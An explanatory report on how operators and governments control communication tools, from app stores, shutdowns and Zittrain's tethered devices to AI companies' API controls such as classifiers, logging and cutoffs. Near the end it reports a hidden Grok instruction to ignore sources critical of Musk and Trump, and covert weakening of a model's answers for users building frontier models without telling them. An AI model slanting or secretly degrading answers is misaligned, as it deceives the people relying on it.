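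A government that can't get a platform to remove particular posts may block the platform or cut off the internet. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* counted 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries that year, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had at least 95 of them, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*. In 2016, when the UN Human Rights Council condemned such disruptions, the count included shutdowns in only 28 countries.

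Some of the increase in recorded shutdowns may come from better monitoring. The coalition behind the count grew from about 70 organisations in 2016 to more than 366, as Rosson and Anthonio report in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026). The count also gives a brief local outage the same weight as a national blackout lasting weeks. But shutdowns have clearly become a common tool of government, even though a full shutdown cuts off shops, hospitals and the government's own supporters as well as its opponents.

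## Do smartphone owners or app stores decide what a phone can do?

Getting a single app removed from app stores is far more precise than shutting down the internet, and usually requires only one or two companies to cooperate. Google's Android runs on about seven in ten of the world's smartphones, and Apple's iOS runs on nearly all the rest. In most countries, iPhone owners can install only what Apple has approved, whereas owners of early PCs could install whatever they liked.

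### How control survives the sale

Apple uses code signing to keep control of an iPhone after selling it. When Apple approves an app, it attaches a digital signature computed from the app's contents with a secret key. Every iPhone contains a matching public key that can check a signature but can't create one. The app won't open if the signature is missing or if somebody has altered the app since Apple signed it. Similar checks protect the operating system, starting from a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite, so the owner can't simply install another system that skips them.

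Because an app needs a signature, Apple can attach conditions to signing it. Reviewers check each new app and update against Apple's rules on malware, privacy, content and payments. For most of the App Store's history, apps that sold digital goods, such as game coins or subscriptions, had to use Apple's payment system, which deducts a commission. Anyone can write an app and install it on their own phone without paying Apple, but it stops working after seven days unless they sign it again.

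An iPhone's owner decides whether an approved app has permission to use the camera, but Apple decides which functions developers can use at all. For years, only Apple Pay could make contactless payments on an iPhone. *First bloom*, a report from the European consumer federation BEUC, lists contactless payment without Apple Pay among the benefits owners gained from EU law.

Apple can also change a phone through updates. AirDrop sends files between nearby iPhones without using the internet, and protesters in China had used it to pass leaflets to strangers. In November 2022 an update limited Chinese iPhones to receiving files from strangers for ten minutes at a time. Apple said it wanted to reduce unwanted files, and it later applied the limit worldwide. Owners can delay an update, but they then miss security fixes. Apple also soon blocks anyone who has updated from returning to the earlier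 version.

Finally, Apple can cancel the certificate behind an app. It did this to Facebook in January 2019, after Facebook used a certificate meant for internal apps to distribute a data-gathering app to the public. Facebook's internal apps stopped working the same day, including the ones staff used to check shuttle times and lunch menus. Apple rarely goes this far. An app removed from the store normally keeps working on phones that already have it until a change in iOS breaks it or its developer turns off the servers.

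### Google asks for names

Android owners have always been able to install apps from a website or a rival store, which is called sideloading. Google is now making developers identify themselves even if they never use its store, Google Play. They must register their apps and provide a legal name, address, email, phone number and possibly government identification, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*.

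The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but so far only for apps from participating stores. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that it will go worldwide from January 2027, starting with seven stores and extending to every source of apps over several months. It applies to certified devices, which come with Google's services. According to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026), the F-Droid project, which runs a catalogue of open-source apps, says these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

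There are two ways round the rule. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without a fee or an identity check. Owners can also allow unregistered apps, but they first have to say whether somebody has asked them to do this, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Simons, 2026, *Take a look*). The delay makes it harder for a scammer to talk a victim through an installation over the phone.

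Android will therefore remain more open than iOS, though an anonymous developer will lose most of the people who won't wait a day to install an app. Google's *Android developer verification timeline* describes one aim of the rule as removing "the cover of anonymity from bad actors". The rule also removes anonymity from developers whose apps a government objects to, and that government will know it can ask Google for their names.

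### What the stores charge

Before app stores, mobile networks largely decided which programs appeared on phones, and a small developer had little chance of getting a deal with them. Apple's store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps and grew to around two million. An Apple developer account costs $99 a year and Google's costs $25 once, and either one gives a single programmer access to customers in most of the world. Phone owners got cheap software that they could install with one tap and remove just as easily.

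Apple charges no commission on physical goods and services, such as shoes or taxi rides. An Apple-funded estimate put total sales through apps at $1.3 trillion in 2024, more than 90% of which carried no commission. Sales of digital goods, where the commission applies, came to $131 billion. Apple's services business, which includes the App Store, advertising and online storage, had revenue of $109 billion in the 2025 financial year. In a lawsuit over the commissions, an expert for Apple's opponent estimated that the store's operating margin was above 75%, which Apple disputed.

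The standard rates now depend on where the customer lives. Apple (2026) announced the current European ones in August.

| How the customer buys | EU, since October 2026 | Japan, since December 2025 | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment system | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| Another payment system inside the app | 20% | 21% | not allowed |
| A link from the app to a website | 15% | 15% | 0% for now |
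| An app from outside the App Store | 5% | 5% | not allowed |

Most developers qualify for lower commission rates, generally 15% when they use Apple's own payment system. Developers sometimes pass the commission on to customers. In 2015 Spotify charged $12.99 a month for a subscription bought in its iPhone app and $9.99 on its website. After Apple took its 30%, Spotify received $9.09 from the app subscription. Apple's rules stopped Spotify from mentioning the lower price in the app.

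### Does app review make phones safer?

Google's *Android developer verification* defends the new identity rule with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Google ran the analysis itself, and people who sideload may look for riskier software, so Google's checks may not explain the whole difference.

In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021) used a security company's records from 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019 to count unwanted apps, which include apps with aggressive advertising as well as malware. About 0.6% of installations from Google Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other stores. But Google Play supplied 87% of all installations, so it was still the source of 67% of the unwanted ones.

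The evidence on Apple is mixed too. An Apple executive testified at a 2021 trial that the Mac, whose owners can install software from anywhere, had more malware than the company found acceptable. In a message disclosed in the same trial, Apple's head of fraud engineering compared app review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. The judge still accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple's restrictions.

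I think a narrower check could provide much of this protection.

In the EU, apps from outside the App Store still have to pass what Apple calls notarization, a basic check of whether they work and whether they pose serious threats. Apple warns that a dishonest developer distributing from a website could harm people for a long time before anyone noticed. That is a good reason to scan apps and be able to block dangerous ones, but not a reason for the same company to also choose the payment system or decide which political apps people can have.

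### Three apps that governments wanted gone

During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, people used HKmap.live to mark police positions on a shared map. Apple rejected the app, then approved it in early October. Within days the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, accused Apple of helping rioters, and Apple removed the app about a day later. Apple said Hong Kong police had confirmed that people were using it to ambush officers, a claim the developers denied. The map was also a website, so iPhone owners could still open it in a browser.

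Alexei Navalny's Smart Voting app showed Russian voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Russia's regulator demanded its removal in August 2021. Apple and Google kept it available for several weeks, then removed it on 17 September, the first morning of a three-day parliamentary election. Officials had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. People who already had the app could keep using it, and Navalny's team also published its recommendations on YouTube, Google Docs and the messaging service Telegram. Google soon blocked some of that material as well. Pavel Durov, who ran Telegram, suspended the team's bot during the vote, citing a ban on campaigning, although he had refused to block opposition groups on the social network VK ten years earlier.

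ICEBlock let Americans report sightings of immigration agents to other people nearby, and had more than a million users. On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had asked Apple to remove it, and Apple did so that day. Bondi said the app put agents at risk. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, compared it to apps that warn drivers about speed traps, and sued the government in December. Existing users kept their copies, but new users could not get the app, because it had no Android version and American iPhone owners had no other app store.

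No court had ruled on ICEBlock when Apple removed it. As with the impeachment discussion on PLATO, officials needed only to contact the operator. Most removals attract much less attention. Apple reported taking down 1,474 apps at governments' request in 2022, including 1,435 in China, many of them unlicensed games.

### Epic and the price of a link

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment option to the iPhone version of its game *Fortnite*. Apple removed the game within hours, and Epic sued. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sided with Apple on most points but ordered it to let developers link to other ways of paying.

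Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) describes what happened next. From January 2024 Apple allowed links but charged 27% on purchases customers made within seven days of using one. If processing a card payment cost another 3%, a developer kept $7 of a $10 sale, the same as before. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and barred any commission on these sales, which left the developer with about $9.70. *Fortnite* returned to American iPhones the next month, and Amazon's Kindle app added a button for buying books.

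An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but said Apple could charge for costs that were genuinely necessary to support the links. Apple has proposed a standard rate of 15%, while Epic argues for zero, and the rate stays at zero until the judge approves another. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. It will consider only whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for conduct that violates the spirit of an order but isn't mentioned in its text. Spotify and Microsoft also support the contempt ruling, according to *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026).

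Epic had more success against Google, even though Android allowed sideloading. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly, after hearing about deals that discouraged phone makers and developers from supporting rival stores.

### New rights and few takers

The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival app stores since March 2024. Several have opened, including Aptoide, AltStore and Epic's, and the European Commission says developers can now also distribute iPhone apps from their websites. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple appealed but also revised its terms, a step the Commission welcomed, according to The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026).

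Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises this compromise because the Act generally requires steering to be free of charge. Other critics, quoted in Tsai's *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (2026), object that developers still can't reach iPhone owners without a contract with Apple.

So far there is little sign of lower prices. An Analysis Group study examined 41 million transactions between March and September 2024 in apps whose developers had moved to lower commissions. Apple commissioned the study, according to MacRumors' *EU's Digital Markets Act Failed to Lower App Store Prices* (2025). Slashdot reports that developers kept or raised their prices on nine out of ten products. They saved €20.1 million on sales of €403 million, and 86% of the savings went to developers outside the EU.

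The savings were only about 50 cents on a €10 purchase, and six months is a short time for prices to adjust. Many developers also prefer to charge similar prices everywhere, so a discount in one region may not change much. Tsai points out in *Apple-Funded Study on EU Alternative App Store Business Terms* that the study shows developers earning more. The money moved from Apple to developers, and hardly any of it reached phone owners.

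The Act has had a clearer effect on browsers, because it made Apple show iPhone owners a list of them. Aloha, a small browser company in Cyprus, said its EU users rose by 250% in the first month. Aloha started from a low base, but the increase suggests that some people will choose an alternative if they see it at the right moment.

Japan's smartphone law took full effect on 18 December 2025. Eight industry groups surveyed app companies the following summer and received 34 replies from 30 firms. The Japan Online Game Association published the results in *Apple、Google の新規約（スマホ法施行後）の利用状況アンケートの集計結果のご報告* (2026). On iPhones, two respondents used another app store, three used another payment system inside their app, and five linked to a website for payment. Nineteen of those that didn't use another store said such stores had too few users, and 22 of those that didn't link out said Apple's fee was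 too high.

The groups acknowledge that their sample isn't representative, and they want the law enforced more strictly. But 23 of the 34 respondents already took payments on websites that their apps didn't link to, so the respondents had an unusually strong interest in alternatives. Apple had objected to ten respondents' links to their official sites, and nine of the ten removed the links.

Kaori Ishii, in *スマホ新法を巡る諸問題*, argues that demanding free links amounts to free-riding on what Apple has built, and that the law does nothing to protect consumers from harmful apps. A fee that covers Apple's costs would answer the first objection, and the American appeals court reached roughly that position. Other countries are still adding rules. An Australian court has ordered Apple to allow rival stores from March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Apple ordered to open iOS to rival app stores in Australia*,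 and Apple plans to appeal.

### Mobile coverage, protest and trust

Phones can give people leverage over governments even if users have little over Apple or Google. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) studied mobile coverage and protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared how protests changed as coverage spread. Companies might have built towers first in places where unrest was already growing, so the study also compared areas with more and less lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage.

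Coverage had little effect on protest when the economy was doing well. When national growth fell by one standard deviation, protests per person rose by roughly 8% to 23% more in places with full coverage than in places with none. Survey answers suggested this was because people with phones responded more strongly to bad economic news and were more likely to join in when others were protesting.

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) studied the faster networks that made smartphones useful. It combined coverage maps with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare regions that got 3G at different times. Going from no coverage to full coverage reduced the share of people with confidence in their government by about six percentage points. People also became more aware of actual corruption, so at least some of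 the lost trust was deserved. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not benefit.

Most of the African phones could only make calls and send texts, and no app store controlled those functions. The 3G study covers the smartphone era and found no loss of confidence where governments censored the internet.

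## Which features decided whether users or operators gained leverage?

No single feature decided who gained leverage in all six cases. Users did best where they could turn to a rival operator. Where they couldn't, a law binding the operator sometimes protected them. Each row of the table covers several decades and sometimes several countries, so some cells hold more than one answer.

| Tool | Do users own a working copy? | Can users produce? | Independent operators | Can an operator exclude one user? | Can it change or withdraw the tool later? | Legal duties on operators | Who gained leverage over whom |
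|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Yes, of books, but few owned a press | Only through a printer | Many in German lands, one guild in London | Authors and printers, but not readers | Only by seizing copies | Obey bans and, in England, licensing rules | Authors over printers where printers competed; the London guild over authors |
| Radio | They owned a receiver, useless without a station | Amateurs could, most listeners couldn't | Hundreds of US stations, many tied to networks; state control in Germany | Speakers, but not listeners | Yes, overnight | In the US, serve the public interest and treat rival candidates equally | US listeners over governors; networks over stations; the Nazis over their opponents |
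| Time-sharing and Minitel | No | Yes, but Minitel services needed state approval | One per system | Yes, at MIT and on PLATO | Yes | Minitel could remove only illegal services | Minitel's users and services over the state, to a degree; US officials over PLATO's users |
| Personal computers | Yes | Yes | Many hardware makers, one dominant operating system | Not a PC owner, but Microsoft could punish a manufacturer | Hardly, before software activation | From 2002, Microsoft owed large PC makers uniform terms | Buyers over IBM; Microsoft over PC makers |
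| The web | Of their own sites, but not of platforms | Yes | Many hosts, few large platforms | Yes | Platforms can | Few in the US; censorship in China; some user choice in the EU | Early publishers over hosts; later, platforms over developers and users |
| Smartphones | They own the phone, but iPhone apps need Apple's approval | Yes, mostly through an app store | Two | Developers, yes | Yes, through updates | Allow rival stores in the EU and Japan; remove apps in some countries | Apple and Google over developers; voters over some governments |

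### Testing the features

Owning a working copy protected people from losing a tool. Banned books survived in private houses, and Altairs still ran after MITS's founder sold the company. Ownership gave them less protection against high prices, since PC owners still paid what Microsoft charged for Windows. People also gained some leverage without ownership, as when French Minitel users got the telephone administration to drop a feature that worried them.

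Owning a working copy always went together with protection against later withdrawal, partly because of how a working copy is defined, so the six cases can't show which of the two mattered. Where ownership was partial, so was protection. For example, an app that Apple removes from its store keeps working on phones that already have it, but only until an update breaks it.

An operator that runs the computers can both exclude one user and change the tool for everybody, so these two powers also tended to go together. Radio was an exception, because a station could change its programmes overnight but couldn't cut off a single household. This protected listeners from being punished individually, but it gave Germans no leverage over the Nazis after January 1933.

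The ability to produce was the least consistent source of leverage. Reddit's moderators and the iPhone's developers made much of what attracted other users, yet both struggled to get better terms. American radio listeners produced nothing but got more relief money. Producing helped people most when they could take their work elsewhere. A web author with a domain name could move to another host in an afternoon, but Reddit's moderators couldn't move their communities.

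The number of independent operators was the best predictor of whether users gained leverage. Luther had printers under several princes, Father Coughlin found other stations after CBS dropped him, and PC buyers could ignore IBM's new design in 1987. But China's hundreds of social media sites all answered to one government, so having many of them helped users little. Minitel's users won their concession even though its operator was a monopoly. Minitel's service providers could also sue if the state removed them arbitrarily, while web publishers in 1995 had hardly any such rights but did well because hosts competed for them.

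Whenever users gained leverage over an operator, they could switch to a rival or a law limited what the operator could do. Neither was always enough. For example, people who disliked Reddit's new prices could use other websites, but Reddit kept the prices. Users also needed something to withhold, such as money, votes or attention, but that is close to the definition of leverage and explains little.

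### Radio listeners and voters

Receive-only radio is hard to reconcile with any theory that users must own the infrastructure to gain leverage. American listeners' sets were useless without a station, and listeners couldn't answer back, yet governors sent more relief money to counties where more households had radios. Strömberg cites a poll on the 1940 presidential campaign in which 52% of voters named radio as their main source of information and 38% named newspapers. Radio also reached rural people and poor readers whom newspapers had served badly.

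A defender of the ownership theory could fairly reply that listeners gained leverage over governors, who didn't run the stations, but none over NBC. This reply narrows the theory to the claim that users need ownership only to gain leverage over the operator, and Minitel is evidence against even that claim.

Elections alone may not have been enough to give listeners leverage either. Germany held competitive elections between 1929 and 1932, but according to Adena and colleagues, the government denied the Nazis and the Communists the airtime that other parties received. American listeners had both rival candidates and hundreds of stations, which by law had to treat those candidates equally. Strömberg's study covers only the United States, so it can't show how much of listeners' leverage came from elections and how much from independent stations.

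### Wu's cycle

The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *The Master Switch* (2010) that American information industries follow a pattern he calls the Cycle. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, sets out its steps. A new technology starts out open and inspires utopian hopes. Customers grow dissatisfied with its quality, and established companies see a threat to their revenue. A business mogul, often with the government's help, then takes control and makes the service run well. The industry stays closed until a new invention opens it again.

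Wu blames consumers as well as moguls. In WNYC Studios' *Tim Wu's The Master Switch*, an interview about the book, he said that Americans' love of convenience and reliability leads them to monopolists. Harvard Law School's *Tim Wu looks at the rise and fall of information empires* reports that Wu considers AT&T typical, because its control of the telephone lines let it both fund innovation and shut it down.

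American radio went from teenage amateurs to national networks, much as Wu describes, and the web went from independent sites to large platforms. The other cases fit this pattern poorly. IBM lost control of the PC while Microsoft was gaining control of its software, so hardware opened while software closed. Minitel began as a state monopoly. London's printers had a guild monopoly before they faced open competition.

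Even Wu's own cases are mixed. After Bell's first telephone patents expired in 1894, independent companies served places that Bell had ignored, and by 1907 they had 3.1 million telephones to Bell's 3.0 million. Wu presents this as an open period. Some of the independents were farmers' cooperatives, but merchants and bankers backed many others. According to Decherney and colleagues, these commercial firms opposed rules that would have made companies connect their networks and hoped to become monopolists themselves. In radio, NBC always had serious competition, and CBS used government pressure to make AT&T open its long-distance lines to other networks.

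The sociologist Paul Starr, writing in The American Prospect (2011), makes a more basic objection, that Wu never identifies a cause that would make industries swing back and forth. Several other theories do. The economist George Stigler argued that firms in a young industry make their own inputs because nobody sells them, and that specialist suppliers appear as the market grows and disappear when it declines. American cable television followed the first part of Stigler's sequence, which is almost the reverse of Wu's. In 1990, half of all cable networks (the companies that supply channels) had ownership ties to cable operators, and by 2009 only 6% did.

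Another theory predicts roughly the same swing as Wu but attributes it to technology. Firms experiment until one design becomes standard, then compete on price and invest in specialised production, which tends to favour tighter control over suppliers. The fact that an industry closed over time is therefore weak evidence that a mogul's ambition closed it.

Wu's later book, *The Age of Extraction* (2025), comes closer to identifying a cause. According to Kim's (2026) review, Wu argues that platforms first create value for people, then buy up rivals and take more from those who have come to depend on them. This fits Twitter and Reddit, which raised their prices after developers had built businesses on their APIs. It also fits the formula for the operator's margin, which rises as the tool improves and leaving gets harder. Kim objects that Wu pays little attention to what users can do and relies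 mostly on American examples.

### Zittrain's tethered appliances

In *The Generative Internet* (2006), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called a technology generative if large numbers of unconnected people can use it to make things its designers never planned. Such a technology saves effort, adapts to many tasks, and is easy to learn and obtain. The PC qualified even when it ran Windows, whose code was secret, because anyone could write a program for it. That openness also let in viruses, and Zittrain warned that frightened users would move to safer devices that outsiders couldn't change.

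*Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) describes how owners of devices that a company can update remotely could lose features they were already using. A Texas jury had found that EchoStar, a satellite television company, infringed TiVo's patents on digital video recorders. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar 30 days to disable recording in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had. EchoStar could do this by sending a software update to the millions of boxes in people's homes. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote about it.

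The customers had paid for their boxes, but Zittrain considered such devices "rented instead of owned". This distinction explains well why ownership is linked to later withdrawal. It also explains why a company might make a change its customers hate, since a court or government can order it to.

Zittrain's account doesn't easily fit devices that are both generative (open to outside invention) and tethered (controlled remotely by their maker). Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010), in *Dr. Generative*, point out that these are separate properties. The iPhone, Zittrain's main cautionary example, at first accepted no outside programs, but by the time of their review, people had downloaded three billion apps from its store. MIT's time-sharing system was also both generative and tethered, since users wrote programs for a machine that MIT controlled. A printed book is neither, since readers can't reprogram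 it and the publisher can't recall it.

Remote control seems to matter more for leverage than generativity does. Writing inventive apps for the iPhone didn't free developers from Apple's commission. Generativity also doesn't explain why Microsoft had so much power over PC makers, whose machines were as generative as any.

Zittrain may also have exaggerated the threat to open devices. A review of his book, quoted by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, calls the choice between open and tethered devices a false one because the two can exist side by side. They do, and this sometimes helps users. The Hong Kong protest map still worked in a browser after Apple removed the app, but ICEBlock had no version for more open phones.

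In *The End of the Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2009) called the three decades of open computing since the Apple II an anomaly. The table fits that description, because only personal computers and the early web let ordinary users both keep a working copy and make things for others without permission.

### Many users and few producers

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, draws on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and AI to claim that technological revolutions spread use widely while production and research stay in few hands. Personal computers came to be dominated by Microsoft and Apple, the internet by Google and a few others, and smartphones by Android and iOS, while use kept spreading faster. About 10% of the world's people owned a PC by the mid-1990s, roughly half were online by 2018, and more than 60% had smartphones by 2020.

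Radio and printing offer a fairer test of the pattern because Makrehchi didn't use them to find it. Radio fits well, since the American audience grew to tens of millions while the networks came to dominate broadcasting. Printing fits less well because, although few people ever owned a press, competition among printers rose in many German cities during the 16th century.

The claim is much more accurate for some layers of computer and phone production than for others. Dozens of companies built PCs and thousands wrote programs for them, but nearly all those machines ran Windows. Anyone can write a phone app, but two companies control most of the distribution.

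Wide use and a small number of producers are also weak evidence of who has leverage. Wide use is a form of access, and even a few producers can face a strict law or a hostile electorate. Linux and the open standards of the web gave people alternatives, and Makrehchi cites them in calling open-source software a durable counterweight to dominant firms. But Google could still decide which ad blockers would work in Chrome, which is also built on open-source code.

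### Politics and competition

Starr thinks political decisions mattered more than industry structure. The early American Post Office was a monopoly, but Congress subsidised the delivery of newspapers regardless of their views. The telephone system became a monopoly around 1920, yet Starr finds no decline in free expression, which he attributes to common-carrier rules that barred Bell from discriminating among customers or their messages. Decherney and colleagues attribute whatever common-carrier duties existed to state utility commissions, not the federal government.

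The telephone is a useful check because it isn't one of the six cases. Bell had no serious rival and could restrict the devices people attached to its network. Judging by the number of operators alone, we would expect trouble for users. As on Minitel, legal duties seem to have prevented much of that trouble. They helped inventors less, because American policy, as Starr accepts, gave Bell too much control over those devices.

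Comparisons of the same technology in different settings also support Starr's argument. The same kind of press served a guild in London and reformers in Saxony. In Germany in 1933, the political effect of listening to the radio reversed within five weeks, although families kept the same radios. Faster mobile internet reduced confidence in governments, except where the government censored the internet.

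Political decisions also helped produce the designs. In *Reinventing Universal Broadcasting*, Hargittai (1998) attributes a medium's development to government, business and users, and stresses the order in which they get involved. Competing private companies developed radio without a common standard, and the US government regulated it later. The government funded the internet's predecessor for decades, and researchers had settled on a common protocol before businesses took much interest. AT&T turned down a chance to take over the network.

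But institutions alone don't easily explain EchoStar's case. Courts could already order the destruction of goods that infringed a patent or trademark, but Zittrain notes that nobody went from house to house collecting fake Rolexes. Connected boxes made a similar order practical in millions of homes. Searching for forbidden books in Tudor England likewise took more effort than the telephone call that got comments removed from PLATO. Institutions largely determined whether anyone used such control and for what purpose, and design determined how much effort it took.

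Competition also depends partly on design. Compaq could copy IBM's PC because of its open design, and web publishers could switch hosts because of shared standards. Starr's view is strongest on leverage over governments. For leverage over operators, the tool's design often determined whether competitors could enter and whether users could switch to them.

### How far six cases can go

Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only six rows. Treating London and Saxony as separate cases, or Weimar radio and Nazi radio, adds a few comparisons, but far too few to isolate the effect of each feature.

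The six cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. The web spread through computers that people already owned, and smartphones gave people another way to reach it. Grimmelmann and Ohm see the iPhone's closed design partly as a response to the viruses and crashes on PCs.

Hindsight affects the choice of cases too. All six technologies reached a large public, so the table leaves out any that an operator or government stifled early. It is also easier to see a feature as important after learning who gained leverage.

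The final column depends heavily on the date. PC buyers had gained leverage over IBM by the late 1980s, but by 1999 Microsoft's power over manufacturers mattered more. Hargittai quotes the historian Susan Douglas on radio in 1899, when it seemed that it might be "the truly democratic, decentralized communication technology people had yearned for". The smartphone row may need changing soon, because the US Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024. Its central accusation is that Apple used monopoly power to make competitors' products work worse and to lock customers in (The Nation, 2026).

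## How much control do AI companies and governments have over the people who use AI models?

People use most frontier models much as Dartmouth students used a shared computer in the 1960s, by sending work to somebody else's machine. Suppose a Toronto firm sells software that summarises reports of drug trials. When a customer uploads a report, the software sends it through an API to Claude Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and displays the answer. Anthropic has several chances during this exchange to inspect the request, refuse it or change the result.

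### One request, step by step

Each request contains a key, a long password that ties it to a paying account. Anthropic therefore knows which customer sent it, and can block that customer alone by cancelling the key. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also asked organisations to verify a government-issued ID before they use some of its more advanced models through the API.

A request's internet address shows roughly where it came from. Anthropic prohibits using its products from within China, as Albergotti notes in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). People can disguise their location with a VPN, so an operator may also check payment details and who owns a business.

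Computing capacity is scarce, so operators limit how much each account can use, and they change the limits often. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, offered subscribers two weeks of Fable at no extra charge, after which they would have to buy credits. The Toronto firm pays for what it uses, but it can still make only a limited number of requests per minute.

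Next, smaller AI systems called classifiers check the request for signs of misuse. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic used them to divert most questions about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told users when this happened. Anthropic feared that people could use the stronger model to design dangerous viruses. It estimated that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a firm that runs drug trials could be affected far more often. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system may also pause partway through an answer while a larger model reads the conversation, and withhold the answer if it breaks the rules. Suspicious activity can also lead OpenAI to review the account's other conversations.

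The firm's software uses a particular version of the model, which is available only while Anthropic keeps running it. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users much less warning in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o the same day. Many people had grown attached to the older model, and after they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who run a model on their own hardware can keep the same version.

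The model also receives instructions that the person asking the question never sees. The Toronto firm writes some of them, for example to keep summaries short, and the operator can add its own. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's engineering leaders said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. Until then, people who asked Grok about misinformation could get a slanted answer without knowing why.

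The operator may keep a record of an exchange after the model has answered. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models to be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' clouds. It wants the records to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on them, to log every time an employee looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns customers that safety monitoring could now also give governments visibility into their use. A court can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others. OpenAI had to keep saving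 new conversations until that September.

Finally, Anthropic bills the firm by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received, a report of 40,000 tokens and a summary of 2,000 would cost

40,000 × $10/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $50/1,000,000 = $0.50.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the latest version, which reduces the cost of the same job to $0.40. The firm running the job benefited, but it had no more say in this change than it would have had in a price increase.

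### Customers turned away

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Windsurf sold a coding assistant, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to save its limited computing capacity for lasting customers. The programmers who used Windsurf had not caused the cutoff and had no way to reverse it. Windsurf got Claude back after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July.

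Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access that August. It said OpenAI's staff had been using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in breach of terms that forbid customers from building competing products or training competing models. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for comparisons and safety tests.

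OpenAI's terms also forbid people to use its models' answers to develop competing models. Both companies have reason to want such rules, because a rival can cheaply copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. But their models can do almost any kind of intellectual work, and the companies keep adding products. A small firm that builds on one of these models may find it hard to know when it has become a competitor.

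In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models. If a Chinese company bought 51% of a Toronto firm that uses Claude, the firm would lose access even if its staff, customers and products stayed the same.

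Anthropic had both national security and commercial reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered. Unlike Bell under common-carrier rules, Anthropic had no legal duty in the United States to serve any of these customers.

### Weaker answers without warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. One paragraph disclosed that if users seemed to be asking for help building frontier language models, Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build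 their own models.

Researchers objected within hours of the launch. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert criticised the company for misleading users by handling this subject differently from its other safety concerns. People who asked about hacking or viruses learned that they were getting a weaker model.

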